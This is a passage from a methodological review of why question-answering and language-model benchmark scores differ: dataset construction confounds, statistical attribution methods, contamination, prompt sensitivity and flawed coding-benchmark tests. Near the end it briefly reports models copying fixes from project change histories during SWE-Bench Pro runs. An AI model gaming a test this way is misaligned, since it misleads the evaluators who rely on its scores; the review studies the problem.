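Differences between writers are a bigger concern in Sugawara and colleagues' study. At most 49 people wrote all 4,340 questions, an average of nearly 90 each. Each person used only one of the two procedures, so the comparison between standard and adversarial collection is also a comparison between two groups of about 25 people. If 2% of the variation comes from differences between writers, the margin of error for this comparison should be about two-thirds wider than one that ignores those differences. The comparison between source texts is much less affected, because every writer received passages from a pool of all seven sources, so one person's habits affect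 all of them. Kaushik and colleagues had 741 writers, which makes it much less likely that a few unusual people produced their result.

Researchers can allow for clusters when they calculate error bars, for instance by resampling whole articles or writers instead of single questions. This makes the uncertainty visible but doesn't reduce it. For the same money, a researcher learns more about Wikipedia in general from five questions on each of 1,600 articles than from 165 questions on each of 48.

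### Cost, and whether the results carry over

Kaushik and colleagues spent $50,000 on their seven-month trial, of which about $22,500 was base pay for writing the questions. The rest paid for pilot studies, bonuses, checking and other expenses of the experiment. At roughly $17,000 per group, a design with 16 combinations would cost more than $250,000.

A smaller design is affordable but not cheap. Sugawara and colleagues paid $2 for each question and another $2 for five people to answer it. At those rates, the two-by-two experiment with 2,700 questions per cell would cost about $43,000 before bonuses and platform fees.

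Careful procedures become cheaper per question with scale. Nangia and colleagues' expert protocol cost more than twice as much per question as the baseline, but most of the extra money went on training, at about $120 for each worker who reached the final round. After training, each question cost the same as in the baseline.

Most of these experiments have been run only once, on one task, partly because they are expensive, so it is unclear how far the results apply elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues used only the first 100 words of English Wikipedia articles. Miller and colleagues took all their newspaper articles from one newspaper, so the result may partly reflect that newspaper's style.

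Replication studies show that the size of an effect can differ greatly between datasets. When researchers repeated the original collection steps to build new test sets, the average model lost 11.7 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on SQuAD. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images. The best model lost 2.9 points on it and the weakest lost 12.5, whereas on ImageNet the strongest and weakest models lost about the same amount.

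A controlled trial can also miss the choice that matters most, because it compares only the options its designers included. Nangia and colleagues used the results of 90 models to estimate how difficult each question was. By that measure, the expert questions were harder than those from the other three protocols but clearly easier than those in CosmosQA and QuAIL, two existing datasets whose makers had asked for particular kinds of reasoning. Those datasets also use different texts, including blogs and personal stories, so the comparison has the confounding that the trial was designed to avoid. Still, it suggests that telling writers what kind of question to ask may increase difficulty more than training them does, and none of the four protocols tested the effect of such instructions.

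## Can the factors be separated by statistics alone, without collecting new data?

An experiment covering all 16 combinations of the four factors could cost more than $250,000, so researchers have looked for explanations in existing datasets. Statistical methods can show how much of a score gap a measured property accounts for, and can compare models fairly when nobody knows why a dataset is hard. But they can't separate factors that always change together.

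### Reweighting one dataset to resemble another

SQuAD models might lose points on Reddit posts simply because Reddit prompts more questions of a kind that models already found hard on Wikipedia. To test this, a researcher sorts both test sets into categories, takes the model's score for each category in the old set, and averages those scores using the new set's shares:

predicted score = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₖsₖ

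Here s is the score for a category in the old test set and q is that category's share of the new one. Miller and colleagues give an example in which half of the old answers are noun phrases, on which the model scores an F1 of 100, and half are places, on which it scores 75. Its overall score is 87.5. If places make up 70% of the new answers, the predicted score is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 75 = 82.5.

Suppose the model actually scores 70 on the new set. Its loss then splits into two amounts:

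87.5 − 70 = (87.5 − 82.5) + (82.5 − 70) = 5 + 12.5

The change in the mix of answers accounts for 5 points. The model loses the other 12.5 because it does worse on the same kinds of answers.

Most of the drop in real SQuAD models' scores also occurs within categories. Differences in answer type, sentence structure and reasoning explained little or none of their drop on Reddit. The evidence for reasoning is the weakest, because only about 16 of the 192 labelled SQuAD questions needed world knowledge, so the models' scores in that category are very rough. The reasoning categories also overlap, so their shares in SQuAD add up to 120%.

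Miller and colleagues grouped questions by how many annotators had given the same answer, and found that models had proportionally smaller performance drops on questions with high agreement. Much of the loss therefore involves questions that people find subtle or ambiguous, though the grouping can't show whether the text or the annotators made them so.

Even with more labels, reweighting can only use kinds of text and questions already in the old dataset. SQuAD contains no product reviews and no questions from people who had seen only a headline, so reweighting its questions cannot show how well a model performs on either.

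### Dividing a loss between inputs and outputs

Cai and colleagues split a loss into three parts, using a method that extends reweighting to data without hand-made categories. The weights come from the model that predicts which dataset an example belongs to. If the two datasets are the same size, each example's weight is proportional to its estimated probability of belonging to the other dataset.

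For the employment model that moved from West Virginia to Maryland, the method attributed 6.3 points of the loss to a changed relation between people's records and their employment, and only 2.1 to changes in the kinds of people. The researchers knew the real cause because they had deliberately left education out of the records, and people in Maryland are more educated on average. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

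A missing variable can therefore look like a change in the relation between input and output. The same would happen in question answering if the description of each question left out an important variable, such as whether its writer had read the passage.

Text also has to be turned into numbers before the method can compare it, and the result depends on how this is done. Cai and colleagues faced this problem with satellite photos, which they represented using each model's own internal features. One model had ordinary training, while the other had learned features that made older and newer photos hard to tell apart.

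| Points lost on newer photos | Ordinary model | Model with matched features |
|---|---|---|
| Change in inputs | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Change in relation between input and output | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

Both models lost about seven points on the same photos, but the main explanation was a change in the inputs for one model and a change in the relation between inputs and labels for the other. A split of the performance gap between SQuAD and NewsQA would likewise depend on the chosen features as well as the datasets.

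The bigger obstacle for language datasets is limited overlap, since a classifier can easily distinguish a CNN article from a Wikipedia paragraph. Suppose it gives 990 out of 1,000 SQuAD examples a 99.9% probability of coming from SQuAD, and the other ten a 50% probability. The 990 get a weight of 0.001 each, or 0.99 in total, while the ten get 0.5 each, or 5 in total. Those ten examples carry 83% of the weight, and by a standard formula for weighted samples, the effective sample size is about 14. If the datasets share no inputs at all, the split is invalid.

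A cruder description, such as question type alone, would increase the overlap. But it would also leave out more variables, whose effects would then look like a change in the relation.

The method is also limited to comparing two datasets at a time, and to scores that are averages over examples. This excludes the F1 score used in classification but not SQuAD's F1, which the scoring script calculates for each question and then averages.

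### Sharing a loss among several causes

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides a loss among any number of causes using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. For every possible set of parts of the data, the method works out what the loss would be if only those parts had changed. Each part's share is the loss it adds when it changes, averaged over every order in which the parts could change.

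The invented model lost 14 points between Wikipedia and reviews. Changing the text alone cost 11 points, changing the mix of questions alone cost 2, and the last point was lost only when both changed. If the text changes first, it accounts for 11 points of the loss and the mix for 3. If the mix changes first, it accounts for 2 and the text for 12. Averaged over the two orders, the text accounts for 11.5 points and the mix for 2.5, which sum to 14.

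This calculation needs a score for Wikipedia text with the reviews' mix of questions, and another for review text with Wikipedia's mix. Reweighting can supply both, because plain questions and world-knowledge questions occur with each kind of text. The four factors of dataset construction give 16 possible combinations of changes, as many as in a full factorial experiment. SQuAD and NewsQA supply scores for only two of them, the one where nothing changes and the one where everything does. The other 14 scores would have to come from reweighting, but SQuAD has no examples from which to build them.

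In Zhang and colleagues' formal version of this condition, anything that can occur in the new data must also be possible in the old data. Their method also requires researchers to measure every relevant variable and know the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which.

They show why the graph matters with a model that predicts y as φx, where φ is a fixed number, and scores itself by squared error. In one world, y comes first and x is y plus noise. In the other, x comes first and y is x plus noise. If the average of whichever comes first moves from μ₁ to μ₂, the error rises by the same amount in both worlds:

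(1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²)

We therefore can't tell from the size of the loss whether x or y caused it. Question-answering datasets were also built in different orders. SQuAD began with passages and TriviaQA with questions and answers, so a single causal graph would misdescribe at least one of them.

The approach works better when researchers understand how the data were produced. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care in the Midwest and tested it in the South, after removing some older patients from the training data. Their method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Including more older patients in training then reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%. Zhang and colleagues' five datasets and Cai and colleagues' examples all contain tables or images, so neither study shows that attribution works on text.

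### Regression within a dataset

Regression can compare questions within a single dataset because they differ in subject and wording but share a collection procedure and interface. In *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021) asked whether models do worse on questions about some groups of people. They used software to find the people mentioned in four datasets and looked up each person's gender, nationality and profession in Wikidata, a public database.

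On Natural Questions, one model correctly answered 82.1% of questions about women and 71.0% of those about men. A gap like this could come from differences in occupation, even if gender itself has no effect on the model. Suppose the model correctly answers 85% of questions about entertainers and 60% of questions about scientists, regardless of gender. If 90% of the women and 50% of the men are entertainers, and the rest are scientists, it will score 82.5% on women and 72.5% on men.

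Logistic regression can separate the two properties by estimating their effects together:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. Each x represents a property of the question, for example 1 if it is about a scientist and 0 if it isn't, and each b is the effect of that property with the others held fixed. Gor and colleagues also included signs of an easy question, such as how many words it shares with the evidence and whether the person it is about appears more than twice in the training data.

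With these properties included, gender had no significant effect in Natural Questions questions about only men or only women. Questions about science and technology had roughly half the odds of a correct answer, but this evidence is weak (p = 0.067). The team had also used the same data to choose which properties to keep, which tends to make p-values too small.

Regression still needs enough examples of each combination. About 40 of the roughly 850 questions about people in the Natural Questions sample concern scientists or technologists. Even if women were as common among these as in the whole sample, only about 11 would be about women. Gor and colleagues warn that they can say little about women scientists, and that the apparent lack of a gender effect could therefore be misleading.

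### Regression across datasets

Procedure and interface don't vary within most datasets, so estimating their effects means comparing whole datasets. Each dataset then counts as a single observation, even if it has 100,000 questions. A regression on the twelve test datasets in the MRQA competition would have only twelve observations for estimating the effects of four factors, each with several settings.

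The settings also tend to occur together. Among the seven datasets compared earlier, NewsQA is the only one with news articles and the only one whose writers saw just a headline and summary, so a regression can't separate the effects of those two properties.

Partial overlap causes a milder form of the same problem. If two factors have a correlation of r across datasets, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of

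1 / (1 − r²)

If two factors have a correlation of r = 0.9, the variance inflation factor is 5.3, so researchers would need about 63 datasets to match the precision of 12 datasets in which the factors varied independently.

### Splitting one dataset by an attribute

Researchers can avoid many differences between datasets by training on one part of a dataset and testing on another. According to Miller and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues did this for question answering in 2020 by splitting ReCoRD, a collection of fill-in-the-blank questions. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues split SQuAD by topic, and Geva and colleagues split datasets by writer.

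Splitting a dataset by an attribute holds constant whatever the whole dataset has in common, but nobody assigned the attribute at random. Articles on history and technology may also differ in length and in which writers chose them, just as men and women in Natural Questions differ in profession. This also works only for attributes that vary within a dataset, which usually rules out the interface.

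Filtering a dataset can also distort the result. ReCoRD excludes every question that a strong model of the time could answer. If one part of the data had been easier for that model, it would have lost more questions, and the parts would look more alike in difficulty after filtering than before.

Splits can also show how a model reaches its answers. Štefánik and colleagues measured reliance on a shortcut, such as expecting the answer to have a certain length, by how much accuracy fell on questions where the shortcut doesn't work. This can reveal a weakness in the model without explaining why one dataset is harder than another.

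### Linear trends and the probit scale

Another approach is to check whether a model does better or worse on a new test set than other models with similar original scores, without explaining what causes the gap. This relies on the regular pattern that Miller and colleagues found when they plotted models' scores on their new test sets against the original SQuAD scores.

The pattern is often closer to a straight line on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100. The probit of a score is the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. A score of 50 becomes 0, 84 becomes about 1, and 97.7 becomes about 2.

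| New test set | R², ordinary scale | R², probit scale | Slope, ordinary scale | Slope, probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| *New York Times* | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| Reddit | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Amazon | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.36 | 0.95 |

Whether the stronger model, BERT-Large, looks more robust than BiDAF also depends on the scale. Between SQuAD and Amazon, BiDAF loses nearly twice as many F1 points as BERT-Large. On the probit scale, BERT-Large falls from 1.45 to 0.87 and BiDAF from 0.75 to 0.16, so the drops are almost equal. The main reason to prefer the probit scale is that the line fits better, and nothing in the theory of F1 requires it.

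A high R² can also be misleading. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict accuracy on new data, a few very weak models sometimes produce a high R² even though the rest show little linear pattern. The paper favours rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists are ordered.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned the trend into a measure. They compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the old test set to 75% on a new one with a model that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the new test set, but it started ten points ahead, so accuracy on the old test set confounds the comparison.

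To remove it, they fit a trend to ordinary models and call the accuracy it predicts β. A model's effective robustness is its distance from the trend:

effective robustness = new accuracy − β(old accuracy)

Suppose the trend predicts 68% for a model that scores 80% on the old test set, and 79% for one that scores 90%. The two models then have effective robustness of +7 and −3.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models under 213 conditions. After controlling for standard accuracy, they found that most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no benefit on natural changes in the data. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, though some models trained on 100 times more data gained nothing.

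A positive value isn't always useful, because a technique can lower accuracy on both test sets and still leave a model above the trend. On a set of video frames, some models trained to resist tampered images were on average 6.7 points above the trend. But those built on one common architecture were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the frames than the same architecture without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also checking whether a technique improves accuracy on the new test set.

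Effective robustness controls for a model's accuracy on the original dataset, but not for how the datasets differ. If a new dataset has different text, annotators and collection procedure, the trend β combines the effects of all three on ordinary models. A model above the trend is more accurate than expected under the combined changes, but the measure can't show which of the changes it is robust to.

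### Why rankings can survive confounding

Datasets that differ greatly in difficulty can still rank methods in nearly the same order. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared 32 question-answering benchmarks using 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020. They trained and tested each approach on each benchmark separately, then measured concurrence, their term for how similarly two benchmarks rank the approaches.

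Their main measure is Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of approaches that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. SQuAD and NewsQA have a tau of 0.87, so they rank about 178 of the 190 pairs in the same order. In Talmor and Berant's results, BERT trained on each of these datasets scored 32 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD, but a gap of that size evidently has little bearing on which approach is better.

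A simple model of scores shows why:

score = quality of the approach − difficulty of the dataset + interaction

If approach and dataset do not interact, the difference in score between two approaches is the same on every dataset. A dataset's difficulty may come from any mixture of text, procedure, interface and annotators, but it cancels out when one approach's score is subtracted from the other's. The gap in scores between datasets, however, depends on that mixture.

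The order changes when the interaction is larger than the difference in quality. Suppose two approaches score 80 and 75 on one dataset, and another dataset is 30 points harder. They should score 50 and 45 on the second, but if something about the new data lowers the better one's score by a further ten points, it will score 40 and rank second.

Liu and colleagues found this on a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank questions about CNN articles, where two versions of one system did unexpectedly badly. They suspect that the way the system prepares text was designed for SQuAD. Similarly, XLNet fell behind 33 other models on the *New York Times* set, but fell only from first place to fifth on Amazon.

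Adversarial filtering can also disturb a ranking. Approaches stronger than the model used for filtering ranked similarly on ReCoRD and SQuAD, but weaker ones did not. Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet-A, a set of photos that one model had misclassified. Models weaker than that one scored close to chance, while scores rose steeply among stronger models. Trends also become looser when a test targets a specific weakness. Miller and colleagues' R² was 0.73 on a version of SQuAD with a distracting sentence added to each passage, compared with at least 0.89 on their own test sets.

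The kind of question matters as well. Among six datasets with human-written questions, three of the 15 pairs had a tau below 0.8, the level Liu and colleagues consider high. All three pairs included DROP, whose questions are about quantities, and the lowest tau was 0.69, between DROP and Natural Questions.

The 20 approaches differ widely in quality, from systems without pretraining to ELECTRA, which makes similar rankings across benchmarks more likely. Models with nearly equal scores could change places in the rankings much more often. Because every approach was trained on the benchmark it was tested on, high concurrence doesn't mean that a model trained on SQuAD will work on NewsQA.

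Similar rankings on two datasets don't mean that the datasets test the same abilities. Liu and colleagues built artificial benchmarks without natural language, and the approaches ranked much the same on these as on human-written ones.

### Challenges from 2025

An overall trend can hide groups of examples on which better models do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in seven collections of new data, including 52,823 online comments labelled as toxic or not. Models with higher accuracy on the original data tended to be more accurate across all the comments, but less accurate on a subset of about 25,000, where the correlation was −0.3 or below.

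A search through thousands of comments could find such a subset by chance, so the researchers chose the comments with one group of models and checked the result with another. Choosing instead the comments that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so hard or mislabelled examples don't explain the reversal. The models ranged from BERT to GPT-2, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

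Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that benchmarks so often show a positive trend because many popular test sets don't include the changes that would make a model's shortcuts harmful. A close fit may then reflect the choice of test data more than the robustness of the models.

Good results on one new dataset may also be a poor predictor of results on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on small samples of SNLI or MultiNLI and repeatedly tested them on seven other inference datasets during training. At each test, they calculated how far the score on each new dataset was from the score predicted by performance on the original one, much as in effective robustness. They then checked whether these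 differences rose and fell together across the new datasets.

Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern. Two test sets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models weren't more consistent. Some of this inconsistency is probably noise, because OPT models scored close to chance on several test sets. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, got 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%. The largest OLMo2 model was well above chance on most of the datasets, but they found no clear pattern for that family either.

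## Which confounders matter for language models that were not trained on one dataset?

When researchers tested BERT in 2019, they knew which dataset it had learned to answer questions from, because they had fine-tuned it themselves. Current language models learn from much of the web, and users give them tasks through a prompt, a written request that may include a few solved examples. There is no single training dataset to compare a test set with, so it is less clear what "out of distribution" means.

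Difficulty also can't be separated from transfer loss in the same way for a web-trained model. Separating them for SQuAD and NewsQA required one model trained only on SQuAD and another trained only on NewsQA. If a web-trained model scores 90 on one benchmark and 75 on another, neither is its home dataset, and outsiders usually can't check how much of either it saw in training. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large web corpus for benchmark questions and classed as contaminated 32.6% of ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, 27.7% of MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and 16.2% of its successor MMLU-Pro. A model can therefore have seen some of a benchmark's questions in training but not others.

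Benchmarks still differ in collection procedure, interface, annotators and source text. Four more confounders become prominent with web-trained models: exposure to the test items during training, the date of the items, the wording and format of the prompt, and the method of grading. A model may score lower on recent questions because they have had less time to spread across the web, or because they concern events after its training data ends.

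### GSM1k

One way to test for exposure is to write new questions that match the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) does this for GSM8K, a 2021 collection of 8,500 arithmetic problems. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each new problem, and the team discarded any where their answer differed from the writer's. This check and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team then removed more to match the numerical size of GSM8K's answers, which left 1,205 problems in the new dataset, GSM1k.

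People could barely tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. They picked out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets.

These checks could miss a small difference in difficulty. The number of problems solved varied by about one from person to person, so a test with 14 people could easily overlook a 10% difference. Matching the number of steps is also an imperfect control. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard questions are for models from the results of thousands of models, using a formula from educational testing:

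probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The correlation between this difficulty and the number of steps was 0.49 in GSM8K and −0.08 in MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. Two sets with the same mix of step counts can therefore differ in difficulty for models.

In 2024, some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. This contrast is better evidence of overfitting than one model's drop. If GSM1k were slightly harder for every model, subtracting one model's drop from another's would remove most of the effect of that extra difficulty. The subtraction is less reliable for models with accuracy close to 100%, because they have few points to lose.

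Exposure to the questions explains only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to lose more accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22b assigned the lowest and highest probabilities, yet they lost similar amounts. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8K. Picking a version this way is the adaptive overfitting that Miller and colleagues looked for in SQuAD models. Overfitted models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 solved more than half of the new problems in GSM1k, although its accuracy was 6% lower than on GSM8K.

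A replica can test for exposure only while it stays out of training data. The team kept GSM1k private at first but committed to publishing it by June 2025. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks, recommends holding back some items for later testing.

### Recited test questions in 2026

A model gives more direct evidence of exposure when it writes out a test question that was not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models continued with other questions from the same test set and their correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 80.1% of GSM8K's test questions this way, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 0.8%.

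The researchers then recalculated each model's scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every recited question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with recited questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when the questions it recited earn no credit. Its GSM8K score drops 74 points, from 91.2 to 17.2. This penalty is harsh because a model might have solved many of the recited questions anyway. ERNIE got 92% of the recited questions right, and 86% (17.2/19.9) of the remaining 19.9%. The 74-point drop therefore probably overstates the effect of exposure by a wide margin. The six-point difference between these two accuracies may understate it, since ERNIE may also have trained on questions that it didn't recite.

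The same paper reran MaxxBench, a test that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks and updates the grading to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than those on GSM1k but harder to interpret, because the changed tasks may be more difficult. Human scores on both versions would help to show whether they are.

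A comparison of two Kimi models on the same tasks avoids that problem. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included rules from the hidden grading tests on 9 of 63 tasks, although these rules were not in its instructions or in anything it encountered while working. Its predecessor's output included such rules on one task. A more capable model might guess some of these rules, but exposure to them during training is a likelier explanation for many.

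### Exposure that a replica misses

If training on test questions also helps with new questions of the same kind, a replica will underestimate the effect of that training. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* using Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They fine-tuned it on exact or reworded copies of half of a benchmark's questions, then tested it on both halves.

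| Benchmark and copies used | Gain on the copied half (points) | Gain on the other half (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), exact or reworded | about 20 | about 20 | about 0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), exact | 11.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| MBPP (short Python programs), exact | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| MBPP, reworded | 2 | 7 | −5 |

A newly written replica resembles the other half, so a researcher who used one would get only the results in the last column. On MuSR, the score would be 20 points higher, and the researcher could not detect the difference from the replica alone.

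Whether that gain counts as inflation depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Olmo 3 got better at MuSR's kind of question, but its scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed the same. Those benchmarks were weak controls because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on one and another tested science instead of logic. The fine-tuning data also included worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, so Olmo 3 may have learned a better method as well as the questions.

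Reworded copies of benchmark questions are common and hard to remove. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one in Olmo 3's training data for every MBPP problem, and no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the copies they found. When training data contained reworded copies at their estimated natural rate, about four in every 10,000 items, scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

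The effect of contamination also depends on later training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of MATH's test set to the training data of small models. A single copy lowered error below the level estimated for unlimited training on uncontaminated data, but further training on fresh data reduced the effect. Two models trained on the same test question could therefore benefit from it by different amounts.

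### Changing only the wording

Rewording a question changes the prompt but not the subject or the correct answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and RACE. GPT-4o mini wrote five new versions of each question, and the answer options stayed in their original order. Across the six wordings, the average model changed its answer at least once on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

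The team also built 1,000 test sets per benchmark by picking a wording for each question at random. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on the middle half of these sets, ranked by score, and only one scored lower. This is better evidence that drops are common than that they are large. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the random sets hardly differ in score, and a drop of well under one point could be enough to put a model among the 28.

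Some of the drop may come from the rewriting, because GPT-4o mini could have made some questions vaguer. The team points out that models averaged 54% on both the first and the fifth rewording, but the averages would also match if all the rewordings were slightly worse than the originals. The team plans to check a sample by hand, which would be more convincing.

Model rankings changed little, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. With 34 models, a tau of 0.9 means that about 28 of the 561 pairs swap places. Average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and most pairs were too far apart to swap. The top five models were all between 83% and 87%, so their order is less certain.

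A question's format can matter as well as its wording. According to *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that reordering the answer options could lower MMLU accuracy by up to 13%.

In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) ranked models by how little their answers changed, not by how many were correct, and reported that these rankings could reverse between datasets. They gave 11 models 16 prompts from each of six datasets, then varied the prompts' politeness, spacing, punctuation, capital letters, length and sentence form. The table shows how much the meaning of three models' answers changed on two of the datasets, where 0 is no change.

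| Model | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.057 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.103 | 0.095 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.154 | 0.068 |

Claude's answers changed more than any other model's on TruthfulQA, while Gemini's changed the most on SimpleQA Verified. The study used only 16 prompts per dataset, so this is modest evidence that the order of the models reverses between datasets. The result also depends on the measure. When the team compared the answers' wording instead of their meaning, Claude's changed the most on all six datasets. The datasets differ in their sources and question writers, so the study can't show why the order changed.

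These results are compatible with the stable rankings that Lunardi and colleagues found, because a model can give different answers to two versions of a question and be right both times or wrong both times.

### Tests that reject correct code

The problems with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, show how collection and grading can affect scores together. Each task starts from a GitHub issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, in one of 12 Python projects. A model receives the issue and the project's code, and it passes if its changes satisfy a set of tests it can't see. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the tasks as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects, which makes both the source text and the solutions easy to find online.

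OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 existing tasks and keeping 500. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

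In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue didn't specify. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One issue described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If passing them requires knowing the original fix, a model without that knowledge could score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required and that appeared in the project's release notes but not in the issue.

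Exposure and grading therefore interact, because knowing the original fix helps most when the tests accept only that fix. Repairing the tests would also reduce the advantage of models that had seen the fix. In further checks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of original fixes or issue descriptions, so developers can't assume that exposure affects only one of the competing models.

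The audit covered tasks that o3 often failed, so it reveals little about tests that accept incorrect code. Later in 2026, OpenAI looked for both problems in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of the public tasks. AI agents and a researcher classed 27.4% of all 731 tasks as broken and found that 4.1% had tests that could accept incomplete fixes. A group of engineers put these figures at 34.1% and 9.4%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

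Models can also find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' change histories. The research group Epoch AI deletes the later part of each project's history and blocks internet access when it runs SWE-bench Verified.

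The software that connects a model to a task, called a scaffold, also affects scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold, test environment and limits on the amount of text. Two published scores for the same model on the same benchmark may therefore differ because of the set-up alone. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, but this has much less effect and would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

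### What papers leave out about human graders

Summaries, stories and other long texts have no single correct answer, so researchers often ask people to judge them. Comparing these judgments requires knowing how each team collected them. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from major NLP conferences in 2024 and 2025 against a list of 20 such details. The median paper reported seven, though they thought most should report 15 or 16.

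| Detail | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities judged, such as accuracy or coherence | 98% |
| Number of texts judged | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Guidelines for annotators | About 50% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Where the team recruited annotators | 35% |
| Pay | 29% |

These figures are generous because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all. For instance, a paper could get credit for calling its annotators "experts" without specifying their field.

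Suppose people judge 80% of one system's summaries accurate in one paper and 70% of another system's in a second paper. If either paper leaves out how the judges were instructed, paid or recruited, a reader can't tell whether the papers differ in these ways, let alone adjust for the difference. Differences between SQuAD and NewsQA were easier to account for because the datasets' makers had documented most of them.

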